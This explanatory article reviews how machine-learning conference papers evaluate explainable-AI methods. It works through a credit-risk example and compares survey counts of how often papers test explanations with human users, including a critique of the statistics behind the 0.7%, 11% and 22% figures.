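# How machine-learning conference papers evaluate explanation methods, and how often they test them with the people they are meant to help

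## What does it mean to test an explanation method?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models and their outputs understandable to people. It exists because many of the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Its main product is the explanation method, a procedure that gives a human-readable account of how a model works or why it gave a particular output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior" in terms a human can understand.

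Papers that introduce explanation methods often claim that the explanations will help people understand, check or correct a model, or make better decisions with it. Researchers can test that claim in several ways, which answer different questions.

### A loan model and the people around it

A bank might train a model on past loans to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) built such a model from the public records of LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. The data covered about 396,000 loans, with 21 features for each, such as income, loan amount, stated purpose and the ratio of debt to income.

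The model returns a probability without reasons. To explain that output, feature attribution scores how much each input feature influenced it. On an image, the scores form a heat map, which researchers call a saliency map. Lenders commonly use an attribution method called SHAP, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). One version of SHAP starts with a typical borrower's feature values and swaps in the applicant's values one at a time, in random order, recording how much the prediction changes with each swap. It repeats this with other orders and averages each feature's changes.

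Suppose the typical borrower has a 20% risk of default and one applicant has a 34% risk. The attribution might assign nine points of the difference to her debt-to-income ratio, seven to her heavily used credit cards, and minus two to her income. The scores add up to the 14-point gap, and the bank displays them as a bar chart.

A stakeholder is someone an explanation should help: a developer, a domain expert, an auditor or someone affected by the decision. The chart has at least four stakeholders, and the bank makes a different claim to each. In the table below, the middle column follows the lending example in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), and the right-hand column gives one result that would support each claim.

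| Stakeholder | What the chart should help them do | A result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Learn the main reasons for a refusal and what would reverse it | More applicants spot wrong decisions, or succeed when they reapply |
| Loan officer | Judge whether the model's recommendation is justified | Officers lose the bank less money than they do with the model's score alone |
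| Auditor | Check that the system as a whole complies with the law | Auditors find more cases of unlawful discrimination |
| Developer | See where the model is weak and improve it | Developers find and repair more faults |

An explanation's success with one group of users is weak evidence that it will help others. A chart that lets a loan officer catch a bad loan in two minutes may be no use to an auditor, who has to know how the model treats thousands of people, or to an applicant who has never heard of a debt-to-income ratio. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act also require lenders to account to applicants for adverse decisions.

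### Other ways to explain the same decision

Arya and colleagues would give different people different explanations. They would show the loan officer prototypes, which are representative or similar examples, in this case earlier applicants who resembled the current one and got their loans. The refused applicant might do better with a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the model would have approved her if she had had $4,000 less card debt.

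A concept-based explanation uses ideas broader than a single feature. It might locate a concept such as "financial strain" inside the model and report how much it contributed to the output. In *Position*, a critique of the field's foundations, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers have never clearly defined "concept", which makes such methods hard to test.

A study can compare several types of explanation on the same task. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants saw an AI's prediction while judging loan requests, and different groups also saw SHAP-style scores, the three most similar applicants, a decision rule or three counterfactuals.

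All of these are post-hoc methods, which explain a model after someone has trained it. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short decision tree or a scoring sheet that the officer can work through by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs checking. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much each word counts in some language models. Researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

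### Testing the chart at three levels

The usual vocabulary for evaluation comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper distinguishes three levels of evaluation by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

**Application-grounded evaluation** tests an explanation method with domain experts doing the real task. For the bank's chart, loan officers would decide real applications and the bank would measure how well they did. Defaults take years to show up, so the study would probably use old loans with known outcomes. Even that is a compromise, because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

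The choice of conditions to compare matters as much as the choice of participants. Officers should decide some cases from the application alone, some with the model's score added, and some with both the score and the chart. Without the score-only condition, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the chart or entirely from the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran these conditions with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer, whose task is similar to the loan officers'. They also tested random and irrelevant explanations as a kind of placebo.

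Their study also shows how much depends on the measure. In an earlier experiment at the same retailer, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), the researchers balanced the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent, scored the analysts on accuracy, and credited the explanations with an improvement. Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same analysts but kept the actual fraud rate of 15%. They also replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret:

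PDR = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

One study measured the share of revenue that a retailer loses through wrong decisions, weighting each kind of error by its cost, and found no evidence that explanations helped on this measure. A bank faces the same choice of measure, because accuracy counts approving a $35,000 loan that defaults and refusing a $1,600 loan that the borrower would have repaid as equal errors.

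If the loan officers did better with the chart, that would be strong evidence that it is useful to them, at least with that model and that bank's customers. It would not show whether the chart describes the model correctly or whether a refused applicant could use it.

**Human-grounded evaluation** tests explanations with lay people doing a simplified task. Lay people are cheaper to hire than loan officers and far easier to find. In forward simulation, a common choice, participants see an application and its chart and predict what the model will output, whether or not the model is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim list two other tasks: choosing the better of two explanations, and saying how the input would have to change to get a different output.

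If participants predict the model better with the chart than without it, the chart conveys something about the model's behaviour to a non-expert. But when the attributions in the chart add up to the prediction, a participant can get the right answer by adding the bars, without understanding the model. A careful study would therefore let participants learn from some charts and then test them on new applicants without charts. Even that study would test a task the loan officer never performs, since the model's output is already on her screen. Finding out whether the chart improves lending would need a separate test.

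**Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses only a proxy metric, a score that a researcher computes without involving people and treats as a sign of explanation quality. For one such metric, the researcher resets the features with the tallest bars to typical values and measures how much the prediction changes. The researcher can do this for thousands of loans overnight. A good score supports a claim about how the chart relates to the model, but it doesn't show what a loan officer or applicant would do with the chart.

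Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, and acceptable when a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical. They say the evaluation should match the claim. Measuring an agreed metric is enough for a paper that claims only to optimise it better, but a claim to improve lending decisions needs to be tested with people making those decisions, or at least doing a closely related task.

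### Faithful, plausible and useful

The levels differ partly because they measure different properties. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a stated task. Terms vary between papers, and Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". An explanation can have any of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

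An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for a separate model's outputs. If the bank trained one on its officers' old case notes, the generator would write "unstable employment" as an officer would, even where the model was reacting to the size of the loan. The applicant would then fix the wrong thing, and the auditor would approve reasoning the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when the reader has to act on the reasons, as a judge does with a prediction of reoffending.

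AlMarri and colleagues found something similar on the LendingClub data. They asked three language models to estimate repayment and to state whether each feature helped or hurt an application. The stated effects often didn't match the models' SHAP scores. I would not rely on the exact extent of the mismatch, because these were small open models from 2024 and SHAP is itself an approximation, computed here with four random feature orders per loan.

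*Faithful but implausible.* Suppose a fault in the bank's records marked many defaulted wedding loans as repaid. A model trained on those records will treat "wedding" as a sign of safety, and a faithful chart will show a long bar for it. An officer would call the chart absurd, but a developer might find it very valuable because it points to the fault in the records. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that you can't tell which just by looking at the explanation.

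An explanation can be faithful to the model but useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz and colleagues use age as their example. If a model would have approved an applicant had she been ten years older, a counterfactual explanation based on her age fits the model's decision boundary perfectly but gives her nothing to act on. An auditor checking for age discrimination would want exactly that explanation, so an explanation can be judged useless only for a stated person and task.

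An explanation can be useful but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the model only when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have no connection with the model's reasoning. A loan chart could help in the same way if it happened to look sensible mostly when the model was right.

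This last case is why Jacovi and Goldberg reject user performance as a measure of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings, arguing that people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Checks on faithfulness have to involve the model. One minimal check is to randomise the model's learned weights, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts from earlier work. If a method produces the same explanation afterwards, it was not explaining the model. Passing this check is not enough to show that an explanation is fully faithful, since faithfulness comes in degrees and a simplified account always loses something.

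### When the participants are not the stakeholders

A user study is any evaluation in which researchers show people explanations and record their performance or opinions. The participants do not have to be the people the method is meant to help. For *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), 165 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in studies that used invented lending and employment decisions, so none of them had a loan at stake.

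Sometimes researchers change the task to suit the participants. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) uses data on home-equity credit but presents the decisions as requests for a higher credit-card limit, because its participants were less familiar with home-equity credit. This is sensible for studying how lay people misread explanations, but it makes the task less like the decision the model was built to predict.

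But lay people are sometimes the right participants. Most adults might apply for credit one day, so they are reasonable stand-ins for applicants, though poor ones for loan officers. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's financial regulator, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they were applying for credit and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident but made worse judgements on average, so a survey of opinions alone would have been misleading.

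The applicant doesn't fit neatly into the three levels, because she is not a domain expert but has a real task, which is to contest her own refusal. Doshi-Velez and Kim seem to allow for this, since one of their application-grounded examples tests a homework-hint system by whether students learn more. On that reading, a study would count as application-grounded if a bank had actually refused its participants, but not if they were only imagining a refusal.

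Role-play can be made more realistic. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans, and some earned bonuses that depended on repayment, but they lacked a loan officer's training and habits. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered randomised trial, gives some real loan officers access to an AI assistant. It has the right people and the right task, but it tests the assistant's advice, so even a large benefit would not show whether explaining the advice adds anything.

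## How many conference papers test explanations with people?

Only a minority of conference papers test explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues read 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found a user study in 22% of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to check 617 papers from 2023 to 2025 for claims of a user study, and it found such claims in 11%. About 5% of the 2014 to 2020 papers included tests with domain experts in a real application. Moshkovitz and colleagues did not ask about tests of this kind.

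### 312 papers, read by hand

Nauta and colleagues chose twelve leading conferences. Five cover AI and machine learning in general (AAAI, IJCAI, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The other seven specialise in computer vision (CVPR and ICCV), natural language processing (ACL), data mining (KDD and ICDM), information retrieval (SIGIR) and the web (WWW).

They searched paper titles for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", which gave 606 results. They then removed workshop papers, tutorials and similar items, leaving 494. Of those, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine-learning model, and 312 of these introduced a new one. All shares below are out of these 312 papers.

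Anyone can repeat a title search, but its results depend on how researchers name their papers. This search would find "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions", which introduced SHAP in 2017, but miss "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced another popular feature-attribution method the same year.

For each paper, the reviewers recorded how its authors had evaluated the explanations. Accuracy scores for the underlying model did not count, since a model can predict well and still come with a poor explanation. They found that:

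- 33% of the papers, about 103, offered only anecdotal evidence
- 58%, about 181, included a quantitative evaluation
- 22%, about 69, included a user study.

These shares add up to more than 100% because a paper can have both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. At least 13% of the papers must have had both.

In the loan example, a paper with only anecdotal evidence might print three applicants' charts, note that debt and income have the longest bars, and say that a lender would expect this. Some papers without a quantitative evaluation instead argued that their model was interpretable by design and so needed no test, and others offered mathematical theory to support their claims.

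Nauta and colleagues also noted who took part in the user studies, which appeared in about 69 of the 312 papers (22%). About 16 of these studies (23%) were application-grounded evaluations, in which experts tested the explanations, so only about 5% of all the papers included such a test. The other 53 or so user studies relied on lay people.

The count could be too low because the reviewers read only the main text of each paper, and researchers sometimes move a small user study into an appendix to meet strict page limits. The count also covers only the paper that introduced each method, so it would miss any user study that a different team published later. Such studies would appear among the 49 papers that Nauta and colleagues set aside because they introduced nothing new, and the number of these papers rose substantially in 2019 and 2020.

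In another respect, the count is generous, because it records only whether a study took place. Asking ten colleagues for their opinion of a heat map would count the same as running a controlled experiment with several hundred participants.

### 617 papers, read by a language model

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at six meetings of the three main machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 and 2024, and ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "explainability", "interpretable" and "interpretability". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2025, to judge whether each paper was mainly about explaining machine-learning models. That left 617 papers, and they used the same model to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each one.

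The researchers asked the language model what each paper claims, because they did not trust it to judge scientific merit. For user studies, they asked whether the paper claims "to conduct a user study with real humans" to evaluate the benefits of interpretability or explainability. A paper with a weak study can therefore still get a "yes".

On average across the six meetings, 11% of papers claimed a user study and 4% claimed a simulated one, in which software takes the place of participants. For example, a program can use an artificial dataset to score how well explanations would support a user's task. At most about 15% of papers therefore claimed to test explanations on people or on a simulation of them, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

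The researchers later applied the same questions to papers from CVPR 2025 and ACL 2025 to see whether the pattern was limited to the three main conferences. The table gives the share of papers at each conference that claim a user study. The rates are published figures, but the counts are inferred as whole numbers that reproduce those rates.

| Meeting | Papers claiming a user study | Inferred count |
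|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 11.4% | 13 of 114 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 11.1% | 14 of 126 |
| ICML 2023 | 10.5% | 4 of 38 |
| ICML 2024 | 8.6% | 7 of 81 |
| ICLR 2024 | 10.9% | 10 of 92 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11.0% | 18 of 163 |
| CVPR 2025 | 19.2% | 5 of 26 |
| ACL 2025 | 19.6% | 11 of 56 |

The differences among the first six rows are too small to interpret. One more user study at ICML 2023 would have raised its rate by 2.6 percentage points.

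CVPR and ACL papers appear to test explanations with people nearly twice as often, but those two figures may be based on very few papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed 79 papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL. No whole number of papers out of 79 or 108 gives the published rates, but 5 out of 26 gives the CVPR rate and 11 out of 56 gives the ACL rate. Totals of 26 and 56 also fit the answers to all but two of the 20 questions. If those are the real totals, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 38% for CVPR and 11% to 32% for ACL. Vision and language researchers may well test with people more often, but these samples are too small to show how much more.

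Moshkovitz and colleagues covered only technical conferences and left out those in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field where user studies are more common. Their explanation for the gap, which they describe as anecdotal, is that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive than computed scores.

### Why 76% can claim an impact when 11% have a user study

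In the newer survey, the language model classified 76% of the papers as claiming to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact of explainability through experiments, which seems to contradict the other figures. Since 11% of the papers claimed a user study, at least 65% claimed such an impact without claiming a user study.

The question's examples of downstream impact are debugging models, improving their performance and identifying spurious correlations, which are patterns in the data that a model relies on even though they have nothing to do with the task. Researchers can do all of these alone. Suppose their new method reveals the faulty wedding-loan records from the earlier example, and they correct the records and retrain the loan model. If the new model predicts defaults more accurately, they have demonstrated a downstream impact even though nobody outside the team has seen an explanation.

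This is better evidence than a few attractive charts because it shows that people could act on the explanations. But those people had invented the method, knew how to read its output and may have known what fault to look for. A bank's developers have none of those advantages, so researchers would still need to test the method with them.

Some papers don't need to test their explanations with people. If a method automatically feeds its explanations back into training, and the paper claims only that the model becomes more accurate, then accuracy is the right test. Neither survey separates these papers from ones that promise to help people such as loan officers or doctors, so 11% and 22% are shares of all the papers on the subject that each survey selected. The share among papers that claim to help people is more important, and it could be higher.

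### How far to trust the language model's count

A language model answered 20 questions about each of 617 papers, giving roughly 12,000 answers. To check them, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 paper-question pairs at random and answered them by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%).

That check covered only 25 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 70% to 96%. The cases were also drawn from all 20 questions, so on average only one or two would have concerned user studies. If every question was equally likely to be drawn, there was a 28% chance that none did.

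Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well coders identify something rare. On the survey's unrounded average, 10.6% of papers have a user study. If that figure is right, a coder who always answered "no" would be correct about 89% of the time on this question but miss every user study.

Two other numbers would be more informative. Sensitivity is the share of papers with a user study that the language model recognises as having one. Specificity is the share of papers without a user study that it correctly answers "no" for. The observed rate mixes the user studies it finds with its false alarms:

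observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians have used this correction for medical screening tests since the 1970s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade or classify text.

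Each row of the next table describes 1,000 papers, of which the language model flags 106, to match the observed 10.6%. Nobody has measured the two error rates for the user-study question, so the first two rows use assumed values. The third row uses values from a different task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested how well another language model, GPT-5.4, classified 164 hand-labelled pairs of peer reviewers' comments as similar or not.

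| Sensitivity and specificity | User studies found | False alarms | User studies missed | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.95 (assumed) | 59 | 47 | 7 | 6.6% |
| 0.70 and 0.99 (assumed) | 97 | 9 | 42 | 13.9% |
| 0.871 and 0.968 (measured on another task) | 77 | 29 | 11 | 8.8% |

In the first row, a coder that is right at least nine times out of ten still inflates the rate by more than half, because most papers have no user study. A 5% error rate on those 900-plus papers produces 47 false alarms, nearly as many as the 59 user studies correctly found. A paper might trigger a false alarm by having people label its training data or by proposing a user study as future work.

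In the second row, the language model is much less likely to report a user study than in the first. It rarely reports one that doesn't exist, but it misses three in ten, which makes the observed rate too low. It may miss a study because the paper describes interviews with four doctors in a single paragraph and calls them "expert feedback".

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out. With the error rates in the first row, the observed figure is too high whenever the true rate is below a third, but with those in the second row, it is too low whenever the true rate is above about 3%. Without measured error rates for this question, nobody can tell whether 11% is too high or too low.

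The correction also assumes that the language model makes errors at the same rate on all papers, which may be wrong. A user study with its own section and table in a vision paper is easier to spot than a brief one in a paper that is mostly theory.

A better check would take little work. The language model flagged only about 66 papers as having user studies, so someone could read them all and remove those that don't. They could also read a random sample of the other 550 or so to estimate how many user studies the model missed. Until someone does this, the safest estimate is about one paper in ten, give or take several percentage points.

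The broad finding doesn't depend on those several points. For half of the papers to have a user study, the language model would have to miss about four out of five of the papers that have one, even if it never wrongly counted a paper as having one. That seems very unlikely, because papers usually mention their user studies openly.

### Has the rate fallen since 2020?

The two surveys don't show that user studies have become half as common, mainly because the surveys counted different kinds of paper.

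Nauta and colleagues' older survey, which found a rate of 22%, included vision, language, data mining, web and information-retrieval conferences, while the 11% comes only from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The 2025 rates at CVPR and ACL are also close to 22%, although they come from small samples. If researchers in those fields have always tested with people more often, the mix of conferences could account for much of the gap. Rates also vary by subject. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, found user studies in 55 of 238 papers, or 23%.

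*The surveys cover different kinds of papers.* The 22% refers only to papers that introduce a method, while about 23% of the papers in the newer survey mainly analyse existing methods. If none of those analysis papers had a user study, the rate among the rest would be 10.6% divided by 0.77, or about 14%. That is the highest it could be, so leaving out the analysis papers could narrow the gap but not close it.

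The topics have also changed. Mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network through its internal components and computations, was still a small field in 2020 but accounts for 19% of the newer papers. Much of this work aims at scientific understanding and isn't meant to help people such as loan officers or applicants. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such research from their main criticism but still count it in the survey.

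People coded the older papers and a language model coded the newer ones. Coding errors could explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, the language model would have to overlook more than half of all user studies.

The rates within each survey also show little sign of a fall. Nauta and colleagues found that the rate stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, leaving out 2014 and 2015 because those years had only eight papers between them. In the newer survey, the rate went from 11.4% to 11.1% in a year at NeurIPS and from 10.9% to 11.0% at ICLR. It fell from 10.5% to 8.6% at ICML, but the number of papers is too small for that to mean much. If the rate really halved, it did so almost entirely in 2021 and 2022, which neither survey covers. That is possible, but the surveys contain no evidence for it.

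Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, and the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share that tested explanations with people did not rise.

Nauta and colleagues have put their list of 312 papers online, so someone could settle whether there has been a decline fairly directly by running the newer survey's questions on the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers in that list. The two rates would then cover the same conferences and come from the same language model. The model's errors would still distort both rates, but probably in the same direction.

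### Were the participants the intended users?

The newer survey's 20 questions don't cover who took part in the user studies, so the latest figure for domain experts at these conferences is still the one from 2014–2020. If experts also took part in 23% of the user studies in the newer papers, about 15 of those 617 papers (2.4%) would have tested their explanations with experts. This extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction.

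Several reviews since 2020 have described who takes part in user studies of explanations. They collected only papers with user studies, so they don't show how often researchers test explanations with people.

*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) comes closest to a count of these papers. It tallied the participants in published user studies, including studies from outside machine-learning conferences. Of the quantitative studies, 110 (87%) targeted lay users, six (5%) targeted only technology or domain experts, and seven had a mix of lay users and technology experts. Only 22% of the qualitative studies, which rely on methods such as interviews, targeted lay users alone, and most of the rest targeted experts. Experts are scarce, so large samples of them are hard to recruit, while lay people may be less willing to sit through a long interview.

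The difference between that 5% and Nauta and colleagues' 23% is not evidence of another decline. The two counts cover different literatures and define experts differently, and one of them excludes qualitative studies, where most experts appear.

Some explanations are meant for lay people, so the share of older papers that tested explanations with their intended users is probably higher than the 5% that tested them with domain experts. A proper count would compare the people each explanation was meant for with the people who saw it in the test.

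Available descriptions suggest that user studies often don't test explanations with the people they are meant to help. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers with user studies and judged that most were "of low fidelity to real-world users and application context". *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that many of the studies it examined recruited college students. Some recruited only two or three domain experts, too few to show that an explanation would help others in the profession.

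## Why do published figures range from under 1% to over 20%?

The figures vary mainly because researchers divide by different sets of papers and count different things as an evaluation. The best-known low figure is 0.7%, from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, a survey by Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Nauta and colleagues found a figure of 22% among conference papers introducing an explanation method. The two results are compatible, as Suh and colleagues started from a much broader set of 18,254 papers that mention explainable AI or something similar, and read 253 of them.

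### The same 128 papers make up 0.7% or 54%

Suh and colleagues spent three months with a professional librarian designing two searches of Scopus, a large database of research abstracts that includes preprints. The first search matched titles and abstracts that had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or that had the abbreviation "XAI", and it returned 18,254 papers. The second search also required a phrase suggesting a test with people, and it returned 253.

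Three researchers checked whether each of the 253 papers reported evaluating its method with people. They excluded 16 papers as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the other 237. Those 128 papers are 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the 18,254.

Neither percentage shows how often researchers test a method that they say will help people. The 237 papers were put in the smaller group because their abstracts mention something like human testing, so a high share of them is almost guaranteed to include it. Suh and colleagues describe this group as papers with "claims about humans", but some matched for other reasons, such as training a model on data from people or comparing its output with labels that people wrote earlier.

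The 18,254 papers have the opposite problem, because they include almost any paper that uses the vocabulary. A paper by an agronomist who predicts crop yields, runs SHAP once and prints the chart would qualify. So would one by a physicist who uses explanations to look for new laws, although Suh and colleagues accept that such work probably doesn't need a broad test with people. They believe this kind of work is a small minority of the field, but they did not count how many papers it includes.

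### What the search missed

The second search required "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" to come just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluate", "validate", "feedback" or "interview". The search left out "study", even though "user study" is the field's usual name for this kind of test. The next table applies the search rules to some phrases that might appear in an abstract.

| Phrase in the abstract | Does it match? |
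|---|---|
| "a human evaluation", "user feedback" | Yes |
| "a user study", "a human-subject study" | No, because "study" is not on the list |
| "an experiment with users" | No, because the words are in the wrong order |
| "40 loan officers tested the charts" | No, because it has neither "human" nor "user" |
| "a model trained on human feedback" | Yes, although nobody tested an explanation |

An abstract with a phrase from the second, third or fourth row could still match through another phrase. Some researchers also leave small user studies out of the abstract, and no search of abstracts would find them.

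The 0.7% is a lower bound because it counts the 18,001 papers that the second search left out as having no human evaluation, though nobody read them to check. Suh and colleagues write that of every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than eight validate their explanations with people. Their data can't support that statement, because all 128 papers they found that did so came from the group that does mention humans.

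Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection that their search was too narrow, and argue that even if it found only a tenth of the human evaluations, the share of papers with one would rise to just 7%. The arithmetic is right, and most papers would still have no human evaluation. But the factor of ten is hypothetical, and they did not estimate how many evaluations their search missed.

There is some evidence that the search missed many papers with user studies. Pičulin and colleagues gathered 607, nearly five times the count of 128. They searched differently, so some of their papers may not be among the 18,254, but both teams may have missed others.

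The share would reach 22% only if the search had undercounted papers with human evaluations by a factor of 31. There would then be about 4,000 such papers, which seems too many for the missing word "study" to explain. The rest of the gap probably comes from a real difference between the two sets of papers, since people who apply an existing explanation method seem less likely to test it than people who invent one.

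Reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers would give a much better estimate. If a sample of 300 contained no human evaluations, the overall share would be at most about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. If it contained 15, the best estimate of the overall share would be 5.6%.

### Weak studies also count towards the 128

Thirteen of the 128 papers do not give the number of participants, and three give only an approximate number. Many also leave out the participants' expertise, workplace and any connection to the authors. Such connections matter because a colleague of a method's inventor may be inclined to call it good.

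Suh and colleagues also criticise the tasks participants were given. Some studies asked only a yes-or-no question about whether the output was explainable. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

A count of only the studies in which participants completed a task would therefore be lower than 128, though Suh and colleagues do not say how many studies there were of each type. So 0.7% is probably well below the share of papers with any human evaluation, but could be much closer to the share with a good one.

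### Earlier counts changed as later papers repeated them

Suh and colleagues took their scoring rule from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), an essay arguing that researchers were designing explanations for themselves. The essay's evidence was a quick check of 23 articles on a reading list that the organisers of a 2017 workshop had compiled from researchers' suggestions.

Suh and colleagues write that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing, but the results Miller and colleagues published are different. Miller's team judged 17 of the articles to be on topic, and 14 of those were research papers rather than reviews or position papers. Four of the 14 (29%) included evaluations based on experiments with people. One of the four introduced LIME, now among the most popular feature-attribution methods.

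The mistake may come from the essay's wording, since Miller and colleagues wrote that "serious human behavioural experiments are not currently being undertaken". Even the corrected 29% is weak evidence about the field, because it comes from 14 papers that people recommended.

Another common figure is 5%, from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. Later researchers disagree about what it measures:

- Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, describe it as the share of papers that "evaluated interpretability".
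- *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) gives it as the share of studies with an empirical evaluation.
- Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, does not name the survey but cites 381 papers, of which 5% "explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation" of explanation methods.

On the third reading, the 5% would be papers *about* evaluation, so a paper that introduced a method and tested it on 200 people might not count. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how often papers include user studies.

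The 2024 overview also misreports Nauta and colleagues' result. It states that domain experts evaluated 23% of the research, but that figure is a share of the user studies alone.

The overview also gives a much higher figure, from *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019), which reviewed 62 papers from 2008 to 2018. According to the overview, 32% of these papers had no evaluation, 59% had only an informal user study, and 9% had a thorough evaluation. At least 59% would therefore have had some kind of user study. A high share is plausible because all 62 papers are about people interacting or collaborating with robots or software agents.

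Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies and noted a lack of user studies. Suh and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 had no user testing, which leaves eight (32%) that did. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 52%, which includes the 23% that a much larger survey of the same subject found in 2025.

The 0.7% figure has started to change too. In a news article about the study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory counts 126 validated papers and says the team "reviewed more than 18,000 papers". Suh says in the same article that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

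### Some counts include tests without people

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covered systems that give advice, from the medical expert systems of the 1980s to film recommenders. Nunes and Jannach searched the literature in August 2016 and kept only explanations meant for end users. Of the 190 papers that presented an explanation technique or a software tool, 40 (21%) evaluated the explanations.

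Nunes and Jannach counted any evaluation that went beyond a toy example, whether or not people took part, so their figure is not comparable to Nauta and colleagues' 22%, although the two look similar. User studies made up 52.4% of the evaluations, which implies about 22 user studies, or roughly 12% of the 190 papers.

Their review also shows how much the figure depends on which papers are counted. They set aside 22 papers that only evaluated explanations, all through user studies. Including these would raise the share of papers with a user study from about 12% to 21%. The higher figure is better for judging how much testing the field does, and the lower one for judging how often a new technique is published with a test.

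The average also combines periods with very different rates. None of the technique and tool papers from the 1980s had an evaluation of any kind, but 13% did in the 1990s, 30% in the 2000s and 36% from 2010 to 2016.

Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, read 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied explanation methods to a practical problem, called a model explainable, and cited SHAP or LIME. In 152 of them (81%), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations. The other 35 (19%) had some kind of experiment, but a computed score was enough to count, so at most 19% included a user study.

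Of the 49 papers that proposed a new explanation method, 16 (33%) evaluated it, compared with 19 of the 138 (14%) that used existing methods. This supports the idea that a broad collection like Suh and colleagues' would have a lower rate than Nauta and colleagues' even with a perfect search. People who use an existing method such as SHAP may assume that its inventors have already tested it.

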